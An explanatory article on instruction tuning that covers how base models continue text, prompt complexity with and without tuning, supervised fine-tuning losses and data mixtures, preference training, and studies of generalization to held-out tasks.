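# Instruction tuning and its effect on command-following reliability and prompt complexity

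## What a prompt has to do with and without instruction tuning

In instruction tuning, a developer takes a language model that has learned only to predict text and trains it further on many kinds of requests, each paired with a good response. The model then follows plain requests, including kinds that were not in the training. Nearly every chat assistant has been trained this way. For a tuned model, the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it produces its own, can often be a single sentence. Without the tuning, the writer has to arrange the prompt so that the desired answer is the most likely text to come next.

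### Why a base model continues a text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, drawn from a vocabulary that is fixed before training. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) starts with LaMDA-PT, a Google model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

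To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, until a special end-of-text token comes up. The probability of a whole continuation y of a prompt x is therefore a product of single steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

This product has no term for obedience, so a request makes an answer likely only to the extent that answers tended to follow such requests in the training text, and often they did not. For example, a question on a web page may be the first in a list of exam questions, in which case the most likely continuation is another question.

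GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, could perform many tasks if users gave it carefully engineered prompts, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). But when OpenAI gave it only a bare request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced four similar requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the company, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

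In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) had already measured the problem on GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. They gave it instructions written for human workers, along with some very simple ones. When told to write the nth word of a sentence, it succeeded 2% of the time. When asked for three sentences about a photo caption, it continued the instructions in 19% of its outputs and the caption in 17%. The judges marked leniently because GPT-2 rarely produced the end-of-text token, accepting any output that began with a valid answer.

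GPT-2 was a weak model, and some of those failures may reflect a lack of ability more than a habit of continuing the text. But much newer base models still show the habit. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, told three base models about an overworked student named Clara and asked for a creative solution to her problem. Llama 3.1 replied with another question, about how she could decide what to do. Gemma 3 added marking rules, including partial credit for good ideas, as an exam paper might. Coding prompts that ended with the mark that closes a block of code frequently got an empty reply, probably because that mark often came at the end of a document in the training text. Cheng and colleagues write that base models "sometimes" respond in these ways, but give no rate.

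For some tasks that involve continuing a text, instruction-tuned models need a longer prompt than base models. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes two collections of machine-written English and Czech, for which models were meant to continue existing texts from their openings. Base models needed only the opening, but instruction-tuned models tended to analyse it, summarise it or answer questions about it until the researchers added an 18-word instruction to continue in the same style and at length.

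### Tuning for one task and tuning for instructions

Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. When *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, models were usually fine-tuned for a single task, such as sentiment classification, on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. This gives strong results on that task, but each new task needs a new dataset, and the model may do poorly on inputs unlike its training examples.

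Instruction tuning can use the same training procedure (described in the next section) on different examples, which cover dozens of tasks or more and each open with a request in ordinary words. When every example is a summary, the model can produce the right output without using an instruction. But if one example calls for a translation and the next for a summary of a similar text, only the instruction distinguishes them, so the model has to use it to respond correctly. Wei and colleagues tested whether this extends to unfamiliar tasks by leaving whole types of task out of the training data and then asking for them in words.

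A user can also specify a task entirely in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues distinguished three ways to do so. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt contains several. GPT-3's few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in its 2,048-token context window. GPT-3 did much worse with zero-shot prompts than with few-shot prompts on tasks such as reading comprehension. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is because an instruction without examples looks too little like the pretraining text. Worked examples avoid this problem by setting up a pattern that the answer completes.

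These methods arrived within about two and a half years. GPT-3 made few-shot prompting the standard technique in 2020. The first models that researchers described as instruction-tuned followed in 2021, including T0 and FLAN, the tuned version of LaMDA-PT. In January 2022, after testing tuned versions of GPT-3 called InstructGPT with customers for more than a year, OpenAI made them the default in its service for software developers. ChatGPT, which made a model of this kind available to the public through a chat window, followed in November 2022. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey of Large Language Models* that after ChatGPT's release, the number of new papers with "large language model" in the title or abstract rose from 0.40 a day to 8.58.

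### One complaint, three prompts

Suppose that a shop wants two-sentence summaries of customer complaints, and that the complaint at hand is 44 words about a broken kettle. With a base model, somebody has to write a few-shot prompt. A short one, with invented examples, could look like this:

> Complaint: The blue coat I bought in your shop lost two buttons in the first week. The assistant told me to sew them back on myself. I would like a replacement.
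>
> Summary: A customer's new coat lost two buttons within a week, and shop staff declined to help. The customer wants a replacement.
>
> Complaint: Your website charged my card three times for one train ticket. The phone line cut me off after forty minutes on hold. Please return the extra money.
>
> Summary: A customer paid three times for one ticket because of a website fault and could not get through by phone. The customer wants the two extra payments back.
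>
> Complaint: I ordered a kettle on 3 March and paid for next-day delivery. It came nine days later with a cracked lid. I have written to Mr Okafor in your returns team twice and had no answer. I want a refund, including the delivery charge.
>
> Summary:

Excluding the kettle complaint, the prompt is 112 words long and contains no instructions. Only the examples show what length and tone the output should have, and that it should end with what the customer wants. The software also has to cut the output at the first line break, or the model may go on to generate a fourth complaint.

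A model tuned only on complaints and their two-sentence summaries needs only the complaint as its prompt. But the shop cannot steer it with instructions. If an employee types "in French, without names" under the complaint, the model will process those words as another line of the complaint and will probably produce an English summary that still names Mr Okafor. To get French summaries without names, the shop would have to collect examples of them and train the model again.

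An instruction-tuned model needs six words: "Summarise this complaint in two sentences." Asking for the summary in French, without names, takes ten. Making the same change to the base model's prompt would mean rewriting both sample summaries in French and adding a name to each sample complaint that its summary leaves out. Even then, the examples would only imply the rule about names. Efrat and Levy cite being able to state outright what not to do as an advantage of instructions over examples.

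Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, ran a comparison close to this one, with news articles in place of complaints. Their instruction was to summarise the article in three sentences. Human judges marked each summary as faithful to the article or not, and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. These are the average results for 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail:

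| Model | Prompt, besides the article | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | instruction | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3, base | instruction and five worked examples | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Pegasus, tuned on summaries | none | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | instruction | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |

When the prompt contained only the instruction, the base model often ignored it. In one case it summarised an article and then added a question about the article's main idea. With five examples in the prompt, it matched the specialised model, but the examples added five articles of 50 to 150 tokens each, plus their summaries. Even an instruction-tuned model with an estimated 350 million parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter base model on coherence and relevance when both had only the instruction.

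The scores in the middle two rows may be too low, because the worked examples and the training data for Pegasus both came from existing collections of summaries, which the judges rated below the output of most of the systems. Poor examples also hurt the instruction-tuned model: on a second set of articles, from the BBC, five of them cut its faithfulness score from 0.97 to 0.77.

In a newer study, *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap for some models. They gave models of up to four billion parameters a news article, an instruction to summarise it in two sentences, and the word "Summary:". They scored each output by its similarity to summaries from two large models. Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 71.38 as a base model and 71.40 after instruction tuning. InternLM2 also hardly changed, while Llama 3.2 with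 three billion parameters rose from 64.31 to 74.41. Some recent base models can therefore summarise from one instruction, at least when the prompt ends on a cue that only a summary fits. The set-up also helped them, because the researchers cut each output at the first line break and removed incomplete sentences, which hides the stray continuations that spoiled GPT-3's summaries.

Worked examples also remain a good way to convey a format. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, requires bare answers such as a number or a place. Base models given five examples followed this format much better than chat models, which sometimes returned a full sentence when the question called for only a year.

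### Two things that "prompt complexity" can mean

Prompt complexity is the amount of text, examples and rules that somebody must write to get the behaviour they want. Some of this is needed to make the model attempt the task at all. In the complaint example, instruction tuning cuts that part from 112 words to six. The rest specifies exactly what the writer wants, and here tuning helps much less, because only the writer knows the missing information. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash. Even a person could not tell from this request what to include or how to lay out the table.

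The shop's six words also leave open whether the summary should give the order date, how to handle a complaint that raises three separate problems, and whether a threat of legal action must always appear. Someone with a single complaint can read the result and ask again, but a company that runs the same prompt on thousands of complaints has to decide these points beforehand and write them down. In a deployed assistant, these decisions usually go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before the user's first message. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, note that such custom prompts can run to thousands of words. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 system prompts from 62 companies, found that most of the text specifies how the product should operate and much less of it concerns values or refusals.

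The first can therefore fall while the second rises, and tuning contributes to both changes. A rule such as "leave out names" is worth writing only if the model acts on it, so people have more reason to write such rules for a model that follows instructions.

How much a prompt can safely leave out depends on what the model does by default. Yang and colleagues listed 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and wrote prompts that each stated only some of them. Three instruction-tuned models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the prompt did not mention it. Yet in 41.1% of cases they met an unmentioned requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements (70.7%) and lowest (22.9%) for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about bad weather.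 The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts without being told to, so a fair part of those prompts may be redundant.

Cutting the redundant lines still carries a risk. Behaviour that the prompt did not specify varied more than twice as much between prompts as behaviour that it did, and was almost twice as likely to get sharply worse when a new version of the model came out. After one update to GPT-4o, the model became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt had not asked for it. A developer who had relied on that default would have had to add a line to the prompt to restore it.

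## How instruction tuning is carried out

Instruction tuning begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer trains a model to reproduce example responses to requests. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but developers usually compute the training loss only on the responses.

### From a record to a sequence of tokens

A training record contains an instruction, often an input for the instruction to apply to, and a response. Here is an invented one for the complaint about the kettle:

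> Instruction: What does the customer want? Answer in three words.
>
> Input: I ordered a kettle on 3 March and paid for next-day delivery. […] I want a refund, including the delivery charge.
>
> Response: A full refund

An instruction such as "Name three citrus fruits" needs no input, so that field can stay empty.

A language model processes a single sequence of tokens, so the software has to join the fields. It uses a chat template, which inserts role markers: special tokens that show whether the text after them belongs to the user or to the assistant. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), on a model built mainly for Arabic, gives the reason: the model has to be able to tell the prompt from the response. In a template, the record looks like this:

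| Part of the sequence | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | no |
| "What does the customer want? Answer in three words." | no |
| The text of the complaint | no |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | no |
| "A full refund" | yes |
| End-of-text token | yes |

A deployed assistant uses the same template. The software inserts the user's message, adds the marker for the assistant's turn, and lets the model continue from there. A tuned model still only continues a text, but in its training a response always followed that marker.

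Masking means leaving tokens out of the loss. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early study of open instruction datasets, the researchers masked everything except the tokens between each assistant marker and the next user marker, so the loss included every assistant reply in a conversation. For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's developers included only the final reply in the loss. They let some of the earlier replies be weaker so that the model would learn to answer well after a poor start without learning to produce one.

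The usual argument for masking the prompt is that the model should learn to respond, not to predict questions, and that it may otherwise memorise prompts (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The evidence is less clear, and masking is best seen as a convention that works well enough. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on the same 30,000 synthetic examples, scored 38.7 on average with masking and 39.4 without. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes giving prompt and response tokens separate weights. Ordinary masking is then the special case where prompt tokens have a weight of 0 and response tokens a weight of 1.

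### The loss for a four-token response

For a prompt x and a response with the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the response tokens:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

The lower the loss, the more probable the model makes the example response. Suppose that "A full refund" is three tokens, which the end-of-text token brings to four. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the loss could change as follows:

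| Token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| full | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| refund | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| end of text | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Whole response | 0.0005 | 7.60 | 0.216 | 1.53 |

Before training, the model would have produced this exact response once in 2,000 attempts, and afterwards it does so more than once in five. The end-of-text token contributes most to the initial loss, because a base model would probably keep writing. Every record therefore also trains the model to stop, which GPT-2 rarely did.

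The loss falls only when the example's exact wording becomes more probable. "Their money back" would answer the question equally well, but the probabilities at each step add up to 1, so raising "A" leaves less for "Their". The software also computes each term using the example's earlier tokens, so it computes the probability of "refund" after "A full" even if the model would have started with "The". As a result, the model gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes.

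Developers also have to decide how to weight responses of different lengths in the training loss. If one response has 990 tokens and another has 10, averaging the loss over all tokens gives the short one 1% of the weight, while averaging over conversations gives it half. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that a single stage of SFT made the model markedly worse at giving short outputs for long inputs. Nvidia fixed this by averaging over tokens in a first stage and over conversations in a second.

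### The same loss for one task or for many

Task-specific tuning can use exactly this loss. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, a survey of instruction tuning by Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), gives separate formulas for SFT on instructions and fine-tuning on a target task, but they differ only in notation.

Instruction tuning differs from task-specific tuning in the distribution of examples over which the software averages the loss. Putting "Summarise this complaint" at the top of every record in the shop's dataset would not make it instruction tuning, because the requests also have to vary. Training on varied tasks without instructions is not enough either. Wei and colleagues tuned a version of their model on the same mixture of tasks as FLAN but left out the instructions, so that an English sentence, for example, came with only its French translation. When they gave this model instructions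 for types of task that were absent from the training, it did much worse than FLAN.

Either kind of tuning can update all of a model's weights or train far fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for instance, freezes the pretrained weights and learns a correction to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. By Han and colleagues' formula, a rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 0.4% as many parameters as the matrix itself.

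### Where the examples come from

Early instruction data came from datasets that researchers had built for single tasks. Wei and colleagues took 62 of them and wrote ten templates for each. These templates were instructions with gaps for the data, and are separate from chat templates. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so that a dataset for classifying the sentiment of film reviews also produced requests to write a review. They picked a template at random for each example and used at most 30,000 examples from any dataset, which kept the largest from dominating.

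If each dataset had only one template, the model could recognise the dataset from a few words without using their meaning. Using ten templates makes the model connect different wordings with the same task. A drawback is that the phrasings partly push the parameters in opposite directions, as Sadrieh (2026) measured in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*.

Converted datasets teach a model to recognise many tasks, but their responses are often just a label or a short phrase. Demonstrations written by people, like those OpenAI collected from contractors for InstructGPT, show what a full answer to an everyday request looks like. Such demonstrations take a lot of work and reflect whoever writes them. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists an unrepresentative group of writers and almost entirely English data as the limits of this method.

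Self-Instruct, a 2022 method, used a model instead of people to write most of the training examples. Researchers started with 175 tasks written by people, showed GPT-3 a few at a time and had it produce new instructions, along with inputs and responses. Software discarded instructions too similar to existing ones and added the rest to the pool for the next round. In 2023, a group at Stanford used a variant of the method to get 52,000 examples from a newer OpenAI model and tuned Meta's LLaMA on them. The result, Alpaca, made it common to train a smaller model on the responses of a stronger one.

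Current recipes mix all of these sources. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is entirely public. The version for ordinary chat, Olmo 3 Instruct, went through SFT on 2,152,112 prompts:

| Kind of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and other reasoning with checkable answers | 470,454 | 21.9% |
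| Coding | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| General chat | 309,538 | 14.4% |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Use of software tools | 227,579 | 10.6% |
| Instructions with precise constraints | 136,833 | 6.4% |
| Safety, including requests to refuse | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
| Languages other than English | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| FLAN's converted datasets | 89,981 | 4.2% |
| Tables and fixed answers | 5,069 | 0.2% |

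People still write many of the requests here, but models write most of the responses. Most of the chat prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the developers replaced older responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

To find out what each kind of data contributes, Ettinger and colleagues tuned an older model on a base mixture of 100,000 examples, then repeated the training with one kind of data added each time. Constraint data raised the score on IFEval, which tests requirements that a program can check, from 61.7 to 74.1. WildChat raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a model judges chat responses, from 5.8 to 19.2. FLAN data left the AlpacaEval score unchanged but raised the score on a set of reasoning tasks from 29.5 to 35.0. Some additions lowered scores on other tests. For example, mathematics data doubled the score on a mathematics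 test, to 14.2, but lowered the IFEval score to 54.0. Each result comes from a single run on an older model, so small differences mean little, but the large gains mostly came on tests that resemble the added data.

### What the responses pass on

SFT makes every regular feature of the example responses more likely, including features that nobody chose. When Nvidia's developers translated English examples for *Nemotron 3 Super*, the responses often lost the format specified in the translated prompts. The model failed to follow instructions in early tests until the developers had another model repair the formats. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, they discarded recordings of programming sessions in which a model had completed the task but left debugging code behind or never run the tests. Ettinger and colleagues removed responses that mention other AI developers, since a model that learns from GPT-4.1's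 answers could also learn to say that OpenAI made it.

Models also pick up the length of their training examples, and developers use this on purpose. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes dropping every reasoning example shorter than 5,000 tokens to concentrate training on long, multi-step reasoning. A model can also learn several styles and switch between them on a cue. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, 2% of the SFT examples showed brief reasoning and a random 3% had their reasoning removed, which gave users a low-effort mode and a mode without reasoning.

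A later round of examples can replace the style a model learned from an earlier one. The developers of Olmo 3 Instruct took a model they had already tuned on long reasoning and tuned it on direct answers. In a test on an intermediate version, including the reasoning stage raised the average score across ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, yet the responses stayed short and contained no leftover reasoning.

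### Training on preferences

After SFT, most developers train the model on comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each response. The main model then generates new responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

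Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets by without a reward model. For a prompt x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, its loss is

−log σ( β · [ log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here p₀ is the probability from a frozen reference copy of the model, usually the model after SFT. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy.

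Imitation includes no bad examples, so it reduces bad habits only indirectly. If a model tends to end its summaries with a needless offer of further help, a pair of summaries that differ only in that offer targets the habit directly. Comparisons can also improve a model after imitation has stopped helping. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made the reasoning version of Olmo 3 worse. They then paired chosen responses from that model with rejected ones from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO on these pairs improved results on a wide range of benchmarks. No person had judged any of the pairs, so "human preferences" is now often a loose description of such data.

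In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval, which uses a model to judge the general quality of answers, from 42.2 to 69.7. The score on IFEval, which tests compliance with exact requirements, fell slightly from 87.7 to 87.3.

Preference data also tends to favor longer responses, so models trained on it learn to be wordy. In a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model had judged for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The developers kept only the chat pairs in which the two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores at first, but the less wordy model performed better after the next stage of training.

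### Where instruction tuning now sits

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, lists the stages in order as pretraining, SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. The last stage is often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response and the model is rewarded for responses that pass. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the same order for Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe that Olmo 3 builds on.

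Several recipes from 2026 add a step in which specialist models teach a general one. In *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026), the Chinese carmaker XPeng describes copying a model after SFT and training the copies separately for mathematics, code, instruction-following and tool use. A single student model then learns from all four. The student writes a response, and training shifts the student's probabilities at each token towards those of the relevant specialist. Unlike SFT, this lets a model learn from its own text, including its mistakes.

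| Recipe | Supervised stage | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3 Instruct | reasoning examples, then 2.15 million instruction prompts | DPO on 259,922 prompts, then RLVR on 171,950 |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | over 7 million examples, in two stages | RLVR, reinforcement learning on software tasks, RLHF |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | model-generated examples for over a dozen domains | RLVR, then two rounds of learning from more than ten specialists |
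| *Turing LLM Post-Training* | about 5.28 million examples | four specialists, then one student |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, Super model | text and images, in two stages | RLVR and RLHF together, then learning from specialists in two stages |

SFT contributes more to final command-following in some models than in others. Turing's IFEval score rose from 58.4 after SFT to 78.7 at the end of training, while the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct rose from 87.7 to 88.8. The two models differ in size and data, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that developers can leave much of the training for command-following to later stages. Very long SFT can also reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, according to Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*.

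Instruction data now also appears at the end of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining, a 100-billion-token stage between the main pretraining and SFT. The base model has therefore already processed many requests with their responses before instruction tuning officially starts. Similar data may partly explain why some recent base models can summarise an article from a bare instruction.

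## General instruction data compared with task-specific data

A model trained on summaries may summarise complaints well but have learned nothing else. Researchers test how far training carries over by leaving one kind of task out of the tuning data, then giving the model a written instruction to do it. Instruction-tuned models do much better on these held-out tasks than models tuned without instructions. On a familiar task with thousands of examples, a model tuned for that task alone usually beats an instruction-tuned model of the same size.

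### Leaving out a whole kind of task

Wei and colleagues sorted FLAN's 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. They held out one cluster at a time and tuned a separate model for each test. Some earlier studies had counted a task as unseen when only the test dataset was missing from the training data, which could still include similar datasets. Wei and colleagues also removed closely related clusters. For example, before testing natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they took out the paraphrase datasets.

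With zero-shot prompts, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It also beat GPT-3 with few-shot prompts on 10 datasets. For these counts, Wei and colleagues used whichever instruction had worked best on separate development data, so a user who words the instruction differently could expect somewhat worse results. In translation, FLAN won all six zero-shot comparisons but lost most of those against few-shot GPT-3.

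FLAN and GPT-3 also differ in their pretraining, so comparing FLAN with its own base model, LaMDA-PT, better isolates the effect of tuning. Tuning improved scores on most datasets. The main exceptions were tasks that consist of finishing a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven such tests, which covered common sense and pronoun reference. A base model already continues text, so an instruction to do so adds little.

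Instructions can even reduce a model's accuracy. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tested T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that they built from Google's T5. T0's median accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when they removed the instructions from the prompts. On most other tests, T0 did well with instructions. The researchers kept four kinds of task, covering 11 datasets, out of its training, and T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of those datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters.

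The two teams got different results with small models. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and found that tuning helped those with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse at held-out tasks. They suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity. Sanh and colleagues, however, measured gains in a model with only 3 billion parameters. They point out that T5 had first learned to fill gaps in text, which may be a better preparation, and that their prompts were more varied. One prompt, for example, presents the user as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions. A later study also found gains in T5 models of every size it tested, so the harm that Wei and colleagues saw in smaller models was probably due to their set-up.

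### The gap to training on the task itself

That later study, *Super-NaturalInstructions* by Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), also measured how much worse a model performs when it has not been trained on the test task. The researchers collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. The instructions average 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN's, because each had to define its task completely. To make Tk-Instruct, the researchers tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 757 English tasks, and they tested it on 119 English tasks of other types. For comparison, they tuned another copy of T5 on 1,000 examples of each test task.

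The scores below are ROUGE-L scores, which measure how closely an output matches the words and word order of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every prompt contained the task's definition and two worked examples.

| Model | Parameters | Tuning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 billion | none | 30.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | none | 45.0 |
| T0 | 11 billion | converted datasets | 32.3 |
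| InstructGPT | 175 billion | human demonstrations and preferences | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 757 other tasks | 62.0 |
| T5 | 11 billion | the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

Training on other tasks therefore raised T5's score by 31.8 points, 12.3 fewer than the 44.1 it gained from training on the test tasks. The gap was much wider on 35 tasks in other languages, at 27.9 points (66.1 against 94.0). Part of these gaps may come from style, since a model trained on a task's reference answers also learns how they are usually worded. People rated 77% of Tk-Instruct's outputs as at least as good as the reference answers.

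T0's low score shows that the benefits of instruction tuning can be narrow. Copying the answer from one of the worked examples would have scored 28.5, only 3.8 points less. Wang and colleagues suspect that their long definitions were too different from the prompts T0 was trained on.

They also varied the prompt, using 3-billion-parameter models. A model trained and tested with only task definitions scored 45.0. Adding two worked examples in both training and testing gave a score of 54.3, and adding two more to the test prompts raised it only to 54.8. Wei and colleagues also found that worked examples helped FLAN on every task cluster, especially on tasks with complex output formats. Instruction-tuned models can therefore work without examples, but adding a couple to the prompt may still be worthwhile.

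### What the instructions add to the training

A version of FLAN tuned without instructions did much worse than FLAN at held-out tasks, as the previous section described. Wei and colleagues also tuned a version that replaced each instruction with a short label such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French", where WMT'14 is the name of the dataset. This version also did much worse than FLAN, whether the test prompts contained instructions or labels.

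The size of the effect is clearer in Wang and colleagues' results. They trained one model with short labels and another with full definitions, then gave both models definitions of new tasks. The model trained with labels scored 33.3, while the one trained with definitions scored 45.0.

In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a model that answers questions about images. They trained on 13 datasets and tested on 13 others, which included four whole categories of task absent from training. They wrote 10 to 15 instructions for each training task. They trained the same starting model, BLIP-2, in three ways: with the instructions, with only the plain inputs and outputs, and with a label for the task and dataset.

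All three versions did about equally well on the datasets used in training. On held-out datasets, the version with instructions was clearly better, while the other two were no better than BLIP-2 had been before the training. A developer who tested only on the training datasets would have seen no reason to write instructions.

In this experiment, Dai and colleagues trained only the component of BLIP-2 that selects information from the image, which in their design also receives the instruction. They did not change the language model, which was already instruction-tuned. The result agrees with the two experiments on text, but it mostly concerns learning what to look for in a picture. None of the three experiments settles whether models use the meaning of an instruction or merely its familiar form, which is discussed in the next section.

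### How many different instructions a model needs

A developer with a fixed budget can collect many examples of a few tasks or a few examples of many tasks. The evidence favours covering many tasks. Wei and colleagues held out three clusters of tasks and tuned a model on between one and seven of the other clusters. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. When Sanh and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, the median score rose each time on all five datasets still held out.

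Wang and colleagues found that performance kept rising with the number of tasks, up to all 757, though each further gain required multiplying the number of tasks. Using more than 64 examples per task brought no improvement. A greater variety of tasks could make up for a smaller model. A smaller T5 model tuned on 757 tasks scored 48.0, close to the 48.4 scored by a 3-billion-parameter T5 model tuned on 128 tasks.

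Real datasets differ in too many ways to show what causes this, so Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, used an artificial task in which they controlled everything. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. The rule applies only to the first match, so "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". The researchers trained small models from scratch on a million examples and tested them on rules absent from the training data.

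They kept the total at a million and changed only the number of different rules, so more rules meant fewer examples of each:

| Different rules | Examples of each rule | Result on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 300 | more than 3,333 | always failed |
| about 400 | about 2,500 | sharp change from failure to success |
| 1,000 or more | 1,000 or fewer | always succeeded |

A model trained on few rules can get every training example right by memorising what each rule does, but when there are many rules it does better to learn the general operation of finding one string and inserting another. This explanation fits the sudden change, although the researchers have no theory to support it and describe their results as purely empirical.

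The training rules also had to be of different kinds. When all the training rules used strings with heavily repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", the models got none of the less repetitive rules right. Adding rules with repeating patterns, such as "abcabc", did not help. The models started to handle ordinary rules only when the researchers added mirrored strings as a third kind.

The threshold of several hundred instructions comes from this toy task and is a poor guide to how many a chat assistant needs. Training on varied instructions also helped a pretrained model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. After training on few different instructions, the model succeeded only when the word to be replaced was missing from the sentence and it had to copy the sentence unchanged.

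### Training on what customers ask for

These studies all used research datasets or artificial tasks. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead started from requests like those its customers made, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

At first OpenAI had hardly any plain instructions to train on, because customers rarely sent them to GPT-3. It hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, to write prompts. Some prompts were tasks the contractors chose themselves, some included worked examples, and others matched uses that people had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on these prompts and put it on a web page where customers could try it. Their requests then became the main source of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 from each customer, and over 96% of the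 data was in English.

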